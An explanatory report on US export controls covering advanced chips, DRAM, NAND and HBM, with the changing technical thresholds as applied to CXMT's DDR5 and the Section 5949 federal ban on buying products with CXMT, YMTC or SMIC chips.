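# Export controls on advanced chips and the continuing trade in ordinary Chinese memory and legacy chips

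## Background: kinds of chip and kinds of trade restriction

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful computer chips and of the machines, software and know-how used to make them. These restrictions are export controls, which are rules on what a seller may send to a foreign buyer. They mostly don't restrict purchases from China, so Western companies can still buy ordinary chips from Chinese factories, such as memory for phones and laptops or the simple controllers that adjust a car seat. Some of these companies have wanted to buy more during the memory shortage of 2026, and people disagree about whether this trade undermines the controls.

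### What each kind of chip does

*The Node Is Nonsense*, an article by Moore in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes a computer at its most basic as logic, memory and the connections between them. Logic chips do the calculating. They include the main processor (CPU) of a phone or laptop, the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train and run AI models, and low-end chips such as the microcontroller, a tiny computer on a single chip that might run a water pump.

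DRAM is a device's working memory. Each cell has one transistor and one capacitor, and the capacitor stores a single bit as electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh its cells periodically, and it loses its data without power. NAND flash is slower but keeps its data with the power off, so phones use it to store photographs and laptops use it in solid-state drives.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of several DRAM dies (bare pieces of silicon), wired together vertically and placed beside an AI processor. It delivers data faster and uses less energy than conventional DRAM, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

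A phone and a laptop both contain a processor, some DRAM and some NAND. An AI server contains far more of each, as well as HBM. Each CPU socket in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from the market researcher Counterpoint. That is about as much as a hundred laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Server drives took 48% of all NAND by volume in the second quarter of 2026, up from 26% a year earlier, according to 박's *삼성·SK하이닉스 낸드 양강…中 YMTC, 키옥시아 제치고 3위* (2026), published by the South Korean outlet iNews24.

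### Process generations and the nanometre label

Chipmakers improve many of their products by shrinking the features on them. Each round of shrinking is a process generation, or node. The industry names nodes in nanometres (billionths of a metre), with smaller numbers for newer nodes.

Until the mid-1990s, the number matched two measurements that happened to be about equal: the gate length, which is the space between a transistor's two electrodes, and the metal half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. Manufacturers cut both by about 30% per generation. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, each cut roughly halved a transistor's area and doubled how many would fit on a chip.

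The measurements then diverged. Moore notes that transistors at the 130-nanometre node had 70-nanometre gates. In 2011, at what it called the 22-nanometre node, Intel switched to FinFETs, transistors whose channel is an upright fin of silicon instead of a flat layer. The gates were 26 nanometres long, the half-pitch was 40 and the fins were 8 wide. Marketing has since made the labels even less precise. Gwennap complains in *Nanometer Nonsense* that both leading foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, let customers advertise a 5-nanometre process as a 4-nanometre one.

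Node names still put chips in rough order of age, but a regulation that relies on them has to specify what to measure. For memory, DRAM makers instead use the codes 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from older to newer, and NAND makers count the stacked layers of cells.

*Running on Ice*, Rhodium Group's 2023 study of Chinese chipmakers, points out that power chips, analog chips and microcontrollers mostly do not benefit from smaller transistors. A chip made on a 90-nanometre line can be state of the art in its own market.

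### Legacy chips, commodity memory and consumer memory

These three terms describe different properties, and a chip can have one without the others, but people often use them all to mean cheap Chinese chips.

"Legacy" refers to the age of the manufacturing process. The US government needed a precise definition for the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories on condition that recipients limit their expansion in China. *Legacy semiconductor*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), sets a separate threshold for each type of chip. Logic counts as legacy at the 28-nanometre generation or older, DRAM when its half-pitch is greater than 18 nanometres, and NAND when it has fewer than 128 layers. Chips with FinFET transistors or advanced three-dimensional packaging never count as legacy. HBM is therefore excluded even if the dies in the stack were made with an older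 process. Other laws define legacy chips differently.

Commodity memory is DRAM or NAND that follows a common industry standard, so a device maker can replace one supplier's part with another's. Many legacy chips are not interchangeable in this way. Engineers write software for a particular microcontroller and, having learned its tools, are reluctant to switch. Rhodium Group describes an exception in GigaDevice, a Chinese firm whose microcontrollers fitted the same sockets as a popular range from Europe's STMicroelectronics. When the European parts ran short during the pandemic, GigaDevice's microcontroller revenue tripled in a year, to $363 million in 2021.

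Consumer memory is memory used in consumer goods, however it was made. Much commodity memory goes elsewhere. Contract prices of conventional DRAM rose in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because North American cloud companies had ordered more server modules, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), which reports figures from the research firm TrendForce. Laptop makers and data centres compete for output from the same factories.

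DDR5 is the current standard for memory in PCs and servers, and its low-power relative, LPDDR5, is used in phones. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, specifies the chip's speeds, its voltages and the signals it exchanges with the processor, but not the manufacturing process. A company with older equipment can therefore make DDR5, provided that the finished chip meets the specification.

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is at least three generations behind its foreign rivals, according to *Should the US Buy from CXMT?*, an essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The essay places CXMT at the 1y and 1z generations, while its rivals are perfecting 1c. It attributes the gap largely to export controls on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Yet CXMT's recent growth has come from DDR5 and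 LPDDR5, according to TweakTown's *Samsung leads the DRAM market in 2026 as China's CXMT gains ground* (2026).

The main disadvantage of CXMT's older process is lower efficiency. Larger cells mean fewer bits from each wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints its chips, and so a higher cost per bit. A Micron executive quoted by Moore considers cost per bit the most important measure for memory. The disadvantage matters less when memory is scarce and prices are high. By industry convention, the 1y and 1z generations are roughly 16 to 17 nanometres, just under the 18-nanometre line in the CHIPS Act rules. By that measure, CXMT's DDR5 is well behind the frontier but still too new to be a legacy chip.

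### Who makes the memory

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the memory market. The two large Chinese makers are CXMT in DRAM and YMTC in NAND. The table uses DRAM shares reported by 凤凰网, NAND shares from Choi (2026), *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, and HBM shares from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Micron's NAND figure is a quarter older and comes from 권 (2026), *中 YMTC 낸드 성장세 거세...日 키옥시아 따라잡고 삼성·하닉 추격*. The DRAM and NAND figures are shares of revenue.

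| Maker | Country | DRAM, Q3 2026 | NAND, Q3 2026 | HBM, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | 38% | 28% | 33% |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | 29% | 19% | 50% |
| Micron | United States | 21% | 15% (Q2) | 18% |
| CXMT | China | 9% | – | not listed |
| YMTC | China | – | 13% | not listed |

TrendForce's separate count of the three DRAM leaders, reported by Evertiq, agrees to within half a percentage point. CXMT's share was 5% a year earlier and 10% in the second quarter of 2026. Counterpoint expects CXMT to come under more pressure as rivals ship the newest, more expensive generation of HBM. Even so, a 9% share of a market worth more than $190 billion in one quarter is about $17 billion.

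YMTC ranked third in the world by volume, with 16% of NAND shipments, but fifth by revenue, because it sells few server drives and gets lower prices, according to Choi. YMTC and CXMT are both strong in ordinary memory, but neither appears in Counterpoint's HBM table. DRAM made on older processes also comes from Taiwan's Nanya and Winbond, which specialise in it and have been filling gaps that the three leaders left as they moved to newer processes. Nanya's revenue for the quarter, about $4.2 billion, was a fraction of CXMT's.

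### The two directions of restriction

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, gives the official history of the American controls in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Its October 2022 rule required a licence to export chips above a set performance threshold to China, and it covered chipmaking equipment and some activities of US persons. The rule also applies to goods from other countries, so a chip from a foreign factory can need an American licence if the factory depends on certain American technology. In December 2024 the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and on more types of equipment.

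All of this governs what goes to China. Restrictions on what comes from China use different legal instruments and affect a buyer differently.

| | Export control | Inbound restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | To China | From China |
| What it covers | Advanced processors, HBM, chipmaking machines, software, know-how | Chinese chips, and sometimes products that contain them |
| Usual form | Licence requirement | Tariff, import ban or ban on government purchases |
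| Effect on a laptop maker that buys Chinese DRAM | None on the purchase itself, but sending technical help to the supplier may need a licence | A higher price, or the loss of some customers |

Two American lists cause much of the confusion. The Commerce Department's Entity List covers parties to which nobody may send controlled items without a licence. The 1260H list covers companies that the Pentagon identifies as Chinese military companies operating in the United States. YMTC is on both, according to CSIS, while CXMT is on the 1260H list and faces a separate export rule for particular end uses. Neither listing by itself forbids a private company from buying these firms' memory chips. But the Entity List can make YMTC's chips harder to produce, because American suppliers need a licence to send it controlled tools.

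### Does the ordinary trade weaken the advanced controls?

Memory is the difficult case because export controls and open trade apply to the same factory. Rhodium Group observes that the 2022 rules extended beyond leading-edge logic to the tools for making memory that was already largely a commodity. A Western firm may therefore buy DDR5 from CXMT, while an American toolmaker may need a licence to equip the line that produces it.

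The case against buying ordinary DRAM from CXMT is based on how closely it is related to HBM. ChinaTalk explains that both go through the same equipment until the stacking stage, and that established makers use large runs of ordinary DRAM to raise the yield (the share of working chips) of processes they later use for HBM. On this view, a foreign order gives CXMT money for AI memory and practice in making it, and a customer as exacting as Apple also brings engineers who help the supplier improve.

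The essay sets out these objections but concludes against them, at least for products sold within China. It reasons that a wafer used for laptop memory cannot also be used for HBM, so a profitable ordinary business might draw capacity away from AI chips. It also considers developing the next generations of DRAM more a technical problem than a financial one, and its conclusion depends mostly on that judgement. If CXMT lacks machines that it cannot buy at any price while the controls hold, foreign orders mostly pay for more of the memory it already makes. But if it is short of money, those orders bring it closer to making the products the controls are meant to deny it. The essay provides some evidence that CXMT does need money, since the company recently sold shares to the public to fund new capacity and research.

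Export controls largely do not target the factories that make older logic chips, and few people argue that microcontroller sales fund AI processors. Rhodium Group found that American policymakers were concerned about "coercive leverage", the possibility that a country supplying the small chips in other countries' cars and medical devices could withhold them and so make any controls harder to keep in place.

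## The technical thresholds for logic, memory and AI memory

Whether CXMT's DDR5 counts as advanced depends on which American threshold is used. The US Export Administration Regulations set limits for finished chips going to China and separate limits for Chinese factories seeking American tools or help. An ordinary DDR5 chip is far below the limits for finished chips. Since January 2025, however, a factory making CXMT's DDR5 has very likely counted as advanced, so American suppliers need a licence to equip it.

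### What the factory thresholds govern

The rule that began the present controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), marked out a category of chip that the regulations now call "advanced-node integrated circuits". A chip belonged to it if it met any of these descriptions:

- logic with non-planar transistors (such as FinFETs), or from the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer
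- DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less
- NAND with 128 layers or more

These thresholds determine what a Chinese factory can obtain from abroad. A company that knows a factory makes chips that meet them needs a licence to send it anything the regulations cover, even an ordinary American spare part. US persons, including American citizens and companies, also need a licence to help a factory in China develop or produce these chips.

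The definition applies only to the parts of the regulations on American jurisdiction and on restricted end uses and end users, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*. It does not limit where the finished chips may go, so CXMT's foreign sales don't depend on how small its memory cells are.

The definition matters more for CXMT than for YMTC. YMTC is on the Entity List, so its suppliers need licences whatever it makes, but CXMT's suppliers first have to work out whether the particular factory makes advanced-node chips.

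The regulations also cover some machines built outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) required licences to send certain foreign tools that depend on American technology to a designated group of companies on the Entity List. In January 2025 the Bureau extended this requirement to any factory in China that makes advanced-node logic or DRAM, whether or not its owner is on the list. The extension did not cover NAND. Countries such as Japan and the Netherlands can earn exemptions by adopting controls that match American policy, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

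### Logic and NAND

The logic threshold has two tests because the nanometre label alone is unreliable. The first uses the label, for which the regulations refer to a chart in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast of chip dimensions. The second covers non-planar transistors whatever their label, so a factory that makes FinFETs meets the threshold even if it markets its chips as 20-nanometre.

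There is a gap between the export rules' threshold for advanced logic and the CHIPS Act's threshold for legacy logic. A 22-nanometre chip with flat transistors, for example, is neither advanced under the export rules nor legacy under the subsidy rules. For memory, the two sets of rules originally used the same figures.

YMTC's NAND chips are far above the 128-layer threshold. The company announced a 128-layer chip in 2020, two years before the rule, and was selling 232-layer chips by the end of 2022. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study how they were made, reportedly counted 294 layers in a more recent YMTC product, about 270 of which store data. Because some layers only switch or support the others, the counting method could decide a case close to 128, but it makes no difference for YMTC. The regulations treat production of the chips in its ordinary consumer drives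 as advanced.

### DRAM: from half-pitch to cell area

Engineers write F for the half-pitch and give the size of a DRAM cell as a multiple of F². The usual modern cell measures 3F by 2F, so its area is 6F². With F at 18 nanometres:

6 × 18 × 18 = 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.00194 square micrometres.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the half-pitch with two measurements. DRAM now counted as advanced if its cell area was less than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it stored more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The first figure is the result of the calculation above, rounded down, and both came from the industry roadmap's description of 18-nanometre DRAM.

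The cell-area and density limits describe roughly the same chip. A square millimetre (a million square micrometres) completely covered with cells of 0.00194 square micrometres would hold about 515 million of them, or 0.515 gigabits. The density limit is 56% of that, because the rest of a DRAM die holds the circuits that select cells and amplify their faint signals.

The bureau gave two reasons for abandoning the half-pitch. One was that a manufacturer could shrink the cell by rearranging it, without making its finest lines any finer. DRAM makers have been working on a 4F² cell, in which the transistor stands upright beneath the capacitor. At a half-pitch of 19 nanometres, which is outside the 2022 rule, switching from the 6F² layout to 4F² would cut the cell's area by a third, from 0.00217 to 0.00144 square micrometres.

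The other reason was stacking, which raises density without changing the cells. The half-pitch rule had therefore missed HBM. The new density measure divides the capacity of a whole stack by the area it occupies on the board. If each die stores 0.15 gigabits per square millimetre, a stack of eight stores 1.2 on the same footprint, four times the limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that its December 2024 definition was intended to prevent future workarounds without changing the current effect of the controls, but within about six weeks it found that the effect had changed. The roadmap's figures came from a theoretical model, and the DRAM that factories built and sold as 18-nanometre had cells about a third larger, on the bureau's figures. In January 2025 the bureau raised the cell area limit to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the density limit to 0.20 gigabits per square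 millimetre, which brought in DRAM factories that the December definition had left out. Under the 6F² formula, the new area limit corresponds to a half-pitch of 20.8 nanometres.

The correction added a third test, which DRAM meets if it has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die, the vertical wires that connect the dies in a stack. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the bureau added this test to ensure that the definition covered all the DRAM it was meant to cover. Because the test applies to each die, a factory cannot avoid it by making dies for HBM and leaving another company to stack them. The bureau also fixed an error in its text, which had set the density limit in gigabits but told companies to measure in gigabytes, a unit eight times larger.

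The January 2025 figures were still in force in August 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect in November and mainly concerns overseas data centres and logic chips. Its summary lists no change to the memory limits.

### CXMT's DDR5 under each version

CXMT makes its DDR5 on a process marketed as 16-nanometre. TechInsights reportedly measured a cell of about 0.0020 square micrometres and a density of about 0.239 gigabits per square millimetre. The table compares those measurements with the three versions of the rule.

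| Version | DRAM counts as advanced if | CXMT's DDR5 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | half-pitch is 18 nm or less | Unclear: 16 nm by its label, 18.3 nm by calculation |
| December 2024 | cell is under 0.0019 µm², or density is over 0.288 Gb/mm² | Outside on both |
| January 2025 | cell is under 0.0026 µm², or density is over 0.20 Gb/mm², or the die has more than 3,000 vias | Inside on the first two |

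The figure of 18.3 nanometres comes from the 6F² formula for cell area. Dividing 0.0020 square micrometres by 6 gives 0.000333, and the square root of that is 0.0183 micrometres. The 16-nanometre label could still be accurate, because DRAM makers tend to name a process after its narrowest repeating feature, and a real cell does not use the same spacing in every direction. But whether CXMT's line fell under the rule in 2022 depended on what one measured, so a toolmaker that wanted to sell to CXMT could argue that it was outside the rule, and a cautious lawyer could argue that it was inside.

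Under the December 2024 text, the chip did not count as advanced because its cell was about 5% too large and its density 17% too low. Under the January 2025 text, the same chip did count, with a cell 23% smaller than the limit and a density about 20% above the minimum. The current definition does not use the label "16 nm", so a company that relied on the label could wrongly conclude that a chip is covered or that it is not.

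Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, told The Wire China in May 2026 that industry lobbying had produced loopholes that let several suppliers keep equipping CXMT and YMTC until January 2025. He called the controls on Chinese memory makers "a huge disappointment". The rules partly support his account. The bureau conceded that its December definition missed DRAM factories it had meant to cover, and it corrected the definition in January 2025, the month Goodrich gives. But it attributed the error to a bad technical reference, and the December definition was in force too briefly to explain years of sales. The ambiguity of the half-pitch test, which was in force for more than two years, is a more likely explanation. The machines CXMT bought before the correction are still in its factories, although American companies may need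 a licence to service them.

The classification also affects how closely an American buyer can work with CXMT. The buyer's engineers may be supporting advanced-node production if they help CXMT improve its manufacturing process. They are much less likely to need a licence for ordinary testing of delivered samples in the United States.

### Limits on finished processors and HBM

The controls on finished chips going to China are based on performance. For processors the main measure is "total processing performance", which is the trillions of operations per second listed on the data sheet multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the main limit at 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Nvidia's A100, an AI processor from 2020, performs 312 trillion at 16 bits and so scores 4,992.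 A chip that scores only 1,600 is also controlled if its silicon area is small enough. Without this second test, a buyer could assemble many small chips to do the work of one large one.

DRAM chips do not do this kind of calculation, so memory needs its own measure. For HBM, the December 2024 rule introduced memory bandwidth density, which is the data a stack or package can deliver per second divided by the area it covers. The limit is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Any product above it needs a licence for export to China, whether or not it follows the JEDEC standard for HBM, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the control by renaming the product.

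The bandwidth is the number of data lines multiplied by the speed of each line, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes. For a stack of HBM3, the generation used in Nvidia's H100, that is:

1,024 lines × 6.4 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = 819 gigabytes per second.

A stack covers about 110 square millimetres, so its bandwidth density is about 7.4 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A typical laptop DDR5 chip has 8 data lines running at 5.6 gigabits per second each, which gives 5.6 gigabytes per second. Its package covers about 90 square millimetres, so its density is about 0.06.

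| Product | Data lines | Speed per line | Bandwidth | Approximate area | Bandwidth density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 stack | 1,024 | 2.0 Gb/s | 256 GB/s | 92 mm² | 2.8 |
| HBM3 stack | 1,024 | 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s | 110 mm² | 7.4 |
| Laptop DDR5 chip | 8 | 5.6 Gb/s | 5.6 GB/s | 90 mm² | 0.06 |

Package sizes vary, but this hardly affects the result. The DDR5 chip would have to fit into less than 3 square millimetres to reach the limit, and the HBM3 stack would have to cover more than 400 square millimetres to fall below it. Space beside an AI processor is scarce, so few designers would accept a stack nearly four times its normal size. Even HBM2, which dates from 2016, exceeds the limit. The low-power memory soldered into thin laptops is much faster than the DDR5 chip in the table, at about 68 gigabytes per second for a 64-line package, but its bandwidth density is still below 0.5.

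The HBM threshold is the clearest of the memory thresholds because it falls in a wide gap between two kinds of product. The main exception is HBM that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor. If the combined product is mainly a processor, only the processor limits apply, so some HBM can still legally reach China attached to a less powerful AI chip.

The HBM limit restricts shipments to China but does not cover stacks that CXMT makes there. The United States can hinder that production only through the factory definition and the controls on tools.

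### The bar on EUV lithography

For some chipmaking tools, an exporter needs a licence to ship to any factory in China, even one that makes only microcontrollers. For others, the licence requirement depends on the buyer and what it produces. The December 2024 package added equipment for making HBM and DRAM to the countrywide list, as CSIS noted.

Lithography machines are the most important entry. They use light to project a pattern onto the wafer, and shorter wavelengths can produce finer lines. The regulations control every lithography machine with a wavelength below 193 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so all EUV machines need a licence for export to any destination in China. ASML has never delivered one to a Chinese customer, because the Dutch government has withheld permission since 2019 under American pressure.

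Older deep-ultraviolet machines, which use light of 193 nanometres, are harder to classify. The regulations estimate the finest feature a machine can print by multiplying the wavelength by 0.25 and dividing by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide an angle of light the lens can gather. An immersion machine, which has water between the lens and the wafer, can reach an aperture of 1.35, which gives a feature size of about 36 nanometres. A dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 gives about 52 nanometres. The cut-off of 45 nanometres therefore separates immersion machines from dry ones.

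Manufacturers can get well below 36 nanometres with an immersion machine by patterning a layer several times. Each new pattern must line up with the last, so the regulations also depend on overlay, the machine's alignment error. Immersion machines with an error of 1.50 nanometres or less are on the countrywide list. Those between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres come under a separate entry, whose restrictions depend partly on the customer. Japan added immersion machines to its own control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024.

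The bar on EUV machines seems more likely to limit CXMT a few years from now than to block its next step. ChinaTalk expects no Chinese EUV machine before 2030 at the earliest, and considers smuggling much less likely than with AI processors because the machines are enormous and cost about $400 million. Both points are persuasive, but the lack of EUV can't explain all of CXMT's gap. Micron produced the 1a and 1b generations, the two that follow 1z, with deep-ultraviolet machines alone, and began using EUV only in the next generation. In principle CXMT could do the same, but it would need more patterning steps, very accurate immersion machines, and good etching and deposition tools, many of which are also under controls.

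### Weaknesses of fixed lines

Companies can design products to stay just below a published limit. The 2022 rule on AI processors included a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with that speed reduced to 400 gigabytes per second. By October 2023 the bureau had concluded that chips the rule didn't cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did, and it changed the test.

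The January 2025 rule describes a more elaborate way around the performance limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security had told foundries to be suspicious of orders for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A customer could order a die with slightly fewer transistors, which would not raise the foundry's suspicion, and then pay a different company to package it into a product over the limit. In response, the bureau now requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nanometres or newer, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted data-centre processor, unless a trusted designer or packager attests otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

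Commodity memory is harder to design around a threshold in this way. Nvidia could slow a link without changing how it made the chip, but to get its DDR5 back outside the current DRAM definition, CXMT would have to enlarge each cell by 30% and reduce the density to 0.20. Up to 23% fewer of the larger cells would fit in the same space, which would add to CXMT's cost disadvantage. Few companies would do this to keep access to American tools unless they needed them badly.

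A more serious weakness for memory is that one site can make products both above and below the threshold. The controls apply to a "facility", and the regulations treat each building as a separate facility. A company could therefore order tools for a building that makes older DRAM, then use them, or the wafers they process, in a building next door that makes advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap in December 2024 with a new red flag, a warning sign that an exporter has to investigate before shipping. If production can pass between two physically connected buildings and one of them makes advanced-node chips, the exporter has to assume that both do. The bureau later told exporters in a slide presentation that the two buildings count as a single facility unless it issues an opinion to the contrary. Another red flag applies when a factory that supposedly makes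 only older chips orders equipment designed for advanced ones.

These measures rely on what the exporter knows, and a supplier in another country can't easily see what a factory does with a machine once it is installed. The conditions on a licence exception for older factories show how much supervision the bureau thought was needed. The exception allows certain companies on the Entity List to receive less advanced equipment if they do not make advanced-node chips. The supplier must give notice 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the machine is still used for permitted work. If the supplier learns that the factory has switched to advanced production, it must notify the bureau within one business day. Only one company was eligible when the rule came out.

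Fixed thresholds also become stricter relative to the market as technology advances, even if nobody amends them. In 2022 a 128-layer NAND chip was a generation or two behind the newest products. YMTC's current chips have more than twice as many layers, and they go into ordinary consumer drives. In DRAM, the cells in CXMT's DDR5 are already smaller than the 0.0026 limit, and those made with its rivals' newer processes are smaller still, so a new laptop will usually contain memory that the regulations class as advanced-node.

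Fixed thresholds may or may not be a flaw, depending on the purpose of the controls. The thresholds should rise as the leaders advance if the purpose is to keep China a certain distance behind them. But if the purpose is to deny China a particular capability, a chip that was dangerous in 2022 is still as dangerous, even though better ones now exist. American officials have mostly described the purpose as denying capability, which is a reason to keep the thresholds unchanged.

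### Why the regulators drew them

The case for controlling logic chips is that small, efficient transistors make it possible to build supercomputers, train large AI models and fit computing power into autonomous weapons. Memory entered the rules for a related reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) lists memory for "high volume and high-performance data storage" among the items of concern. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) received its own control because advanced AI models and supercomputers need its capacity and speed.

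The bureau could have stopped all chipmaking equipment from going to China instead of setting numerical thresholds. In December 2024 it explained that it had "calibrated" the controls to affect advanced production without significantly affecting global commercial supply chains, and it acknowledged that calibrated controls tend to be more complicated than broad ones. The continuing trade in ordinary chips is therefore partly a deliberate result of where the bureau set the thresholds.

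Numerical thresholds also make the rules easier to follow. The law behind the controls calls for a clear understanding, inside and outside government, of which items they cover. A foundry cannot reliably judge whether a customer intends to build a weapon, but it knows which process it is using. In January 2025 the bureau gave this as its reason for relying on the process generation, which a foundry can check at once, and on transistor counts, which it can confirm with the company that packages the chip. Cell area is similarly easier to check than half-pitch, since an outside laboratory can open a chip and measure the area.

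Controls on logic chips can most easily spare commercial supply chains. A 40-nanometre microcontroller is so far from the 16/14-nanometre threshold that no plausible revision would affect it. The corrected DRAM threshold, however, falls in the middle of the ordinary PC market, so the controls also reduce the supply of ordinary memory. Each chipmaking machine that CXMT cannot obtain reduces the amount of memory it can sell, and in a year of shortage, buyers of laptops and phones bear some of the burden.

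## The US government purchasing ban and the Pentagon's list

Export thresholds do not limit who may buy CXMT's memory. The American rule that comes closest is a purchasing ban that applies only to the federal government. From 23 December 2027, federal agencies must stop buying products that contain chips from CXMT, YMTC or SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, China's largest foundry). All three companies are also on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That list matters less than the purchasing ban for an ordinary memory chip inside a laptop, although it sounds more severe.

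### What Section 5949 bars

The ban is Section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal 2023, which Congress passed in December 2022, two months after the first of the current export controls. It covers the three companies by name, along with their subsidiaries, affiliates and successors. The Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Commerce can add other chip suppliers with ties to the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

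Federal agencies buy under a common rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). On 17 February 2026, the FAR Council published a proposal for carrying out the ban, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services*. The proposal contains two prohibitions. Under one, agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include a chip from any of the three companies. This prohibition has no technical threshold, so a simple charging controller from SMIC disqualifies a product just as CXMT's newest DRAM does.

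The other prohibition goes further but covers only critical systems, such as those for weapons, intelligence and military command. An agency may not buy a product for such a system if it uses another product that contains a covered chip. The Council gives the example of a ground station that controls a drone. The agency can't buy the station if the drone contains a covered chip, even if the station itself has none.

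Section 5949 doesn't mention off-the-shelf goods or small contracts, so the Council reads procurement law as exempting them unless officials determine in writing that the ban should apply. The Council and the government's procurement chief intend to make those determinations, which would extend the ban even to "micro-purchases", the small orders that an official can place without seeking competing bids. The ban would cover IT and telecommunications services but exempt most other commercial services, so officials could still book a hotel whose computers contain Chinese memory.

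The comment period closed on 20 April 2026, and the Council appears not to have issued a final rule by early December. The statute sets the ban's starting date, so a delay by the Council would not change it. But if officials never made the written determinations, ordinary laptops could fall outside the ban.

### Inquiry, certification and exemptions

Before bidding, a company would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into the source of the chips in its products. It could begin with its own records and its suppliers' websites. If these did not identify the source, it would have to require its direct suppliers to make their own inquiries and certify the results. For example, a laptop maker might ask the company that assembles its memory modules, because the brand on a module is often not the company that made the chips. Bidders could rely on their suppliers' answers in good faith unless they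 had reason to doubt them, and would not need an outside audit. The Council considered asking for a hardware bill of materials, which lists a product's components, but decided against it for now because of the cost and because the industry makes limited use of such lists.

By submitting a bid, the company certifies that it has made the inquiry and will not supply covered chips, apart from any it discloses. If it later finds or suspects a covered chip, it must report it within 72 hours, although the statute would have allowed up to 60 days. Prompt reporting protects a company from civil liability, but a company that built the product itself must also have made a documented effort to find and remove such chips.

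The Council expects about 45,900 contractors and 229,500 suppliers to make inquiries. It puts the total cost at $530 million in the first year, falling to about $147 million a year from the fourth. These estimates seem low. The Council assumes the average contractor will need 12 hours to make its inquiry and certify the result, which is very little for a company with hundreds of products. It also assumes that 2,295 companies will have covered chips to disclose before winning a contract. It describes this as 5% of contractors and suppliers together, which would be nearly 13,800, but 2,295 is 5% of the contractors alone. The Council admits that it has little information about how many products companies will have to change.

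The main exemptions are these:

- Agencies may keep equipment that they acquired before 23 December 2027, and may use covered chips as spare parts for it.
- Commercial products with no alternative source are exempt until 23 December 2028.
- If the government adds a supplier to the ban after awarding a contract, that supplier's chips are exempt under the contract unless a later modification brings them in.

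An agency head may also waive the ban for renewable periods of up to two years. The agency must show that it can't get a compliant product when it needs one, either at US market prices or at a price that is not prohibitive. It must also find that the waiver would not compromise critical national security interests. A memory shortage would not automatically meet the price test, because a compliant laptop may still be available at the market price even if the shortage makes every laptop expensive.

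### A laptop maker with two models

Suppose a company sells a laptop model with Micron memory to the Department of Agriculture and another with CXMT memory to consumers. Under the proposed terms, the company may keep selling both once the ban takes effect. It must certify that the government model contains no covered chips, including YMTC flash in the drive or SMIC chips on the circuit board. It may not sell an agency even one unit of the consumer model.

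The company does not have to tell consumers whose memory they are getting. The proposal would require only certain chip designers that buy from SMIC, or from a supplier the government has added, to inform customers outside government. Buying from CXMT or YMTC would not trigger this requirement.

The company's own office computers should not matter either, because the certification in the FAR proposal covers only what a company provides to the government. When Congress passed the law, it was unclear whether the ban would also cover what contractors use, according to National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips*. An earlier law, Section 889, does cover contractors' use of equipment from companies such as Huawei. If a company sells IT services, the FAR proposal also seems to cover new equipment that the company uses to perform the contract. A cloud provider might therefore need to keep CXMT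 memory out of the servers it uses for federal work.

The law allows a laptop maker to run separate lines for government and other customers, but the company may find that inconvenient. Commodity memory is interchangeable, so two laptops with the same model number may contain DRAM from different makers. To certify the government model, the company would have to stop mixing suppliers or track the memory in each unit. It would also need separate stocks of parts for assembly and repairs. A manufacturer that sells through resellers doesn't always know who the final customer will be. Contractors would have to pass the ban on to their subcontractors for electronics, so private companies could also request laptops without Chinese chips.

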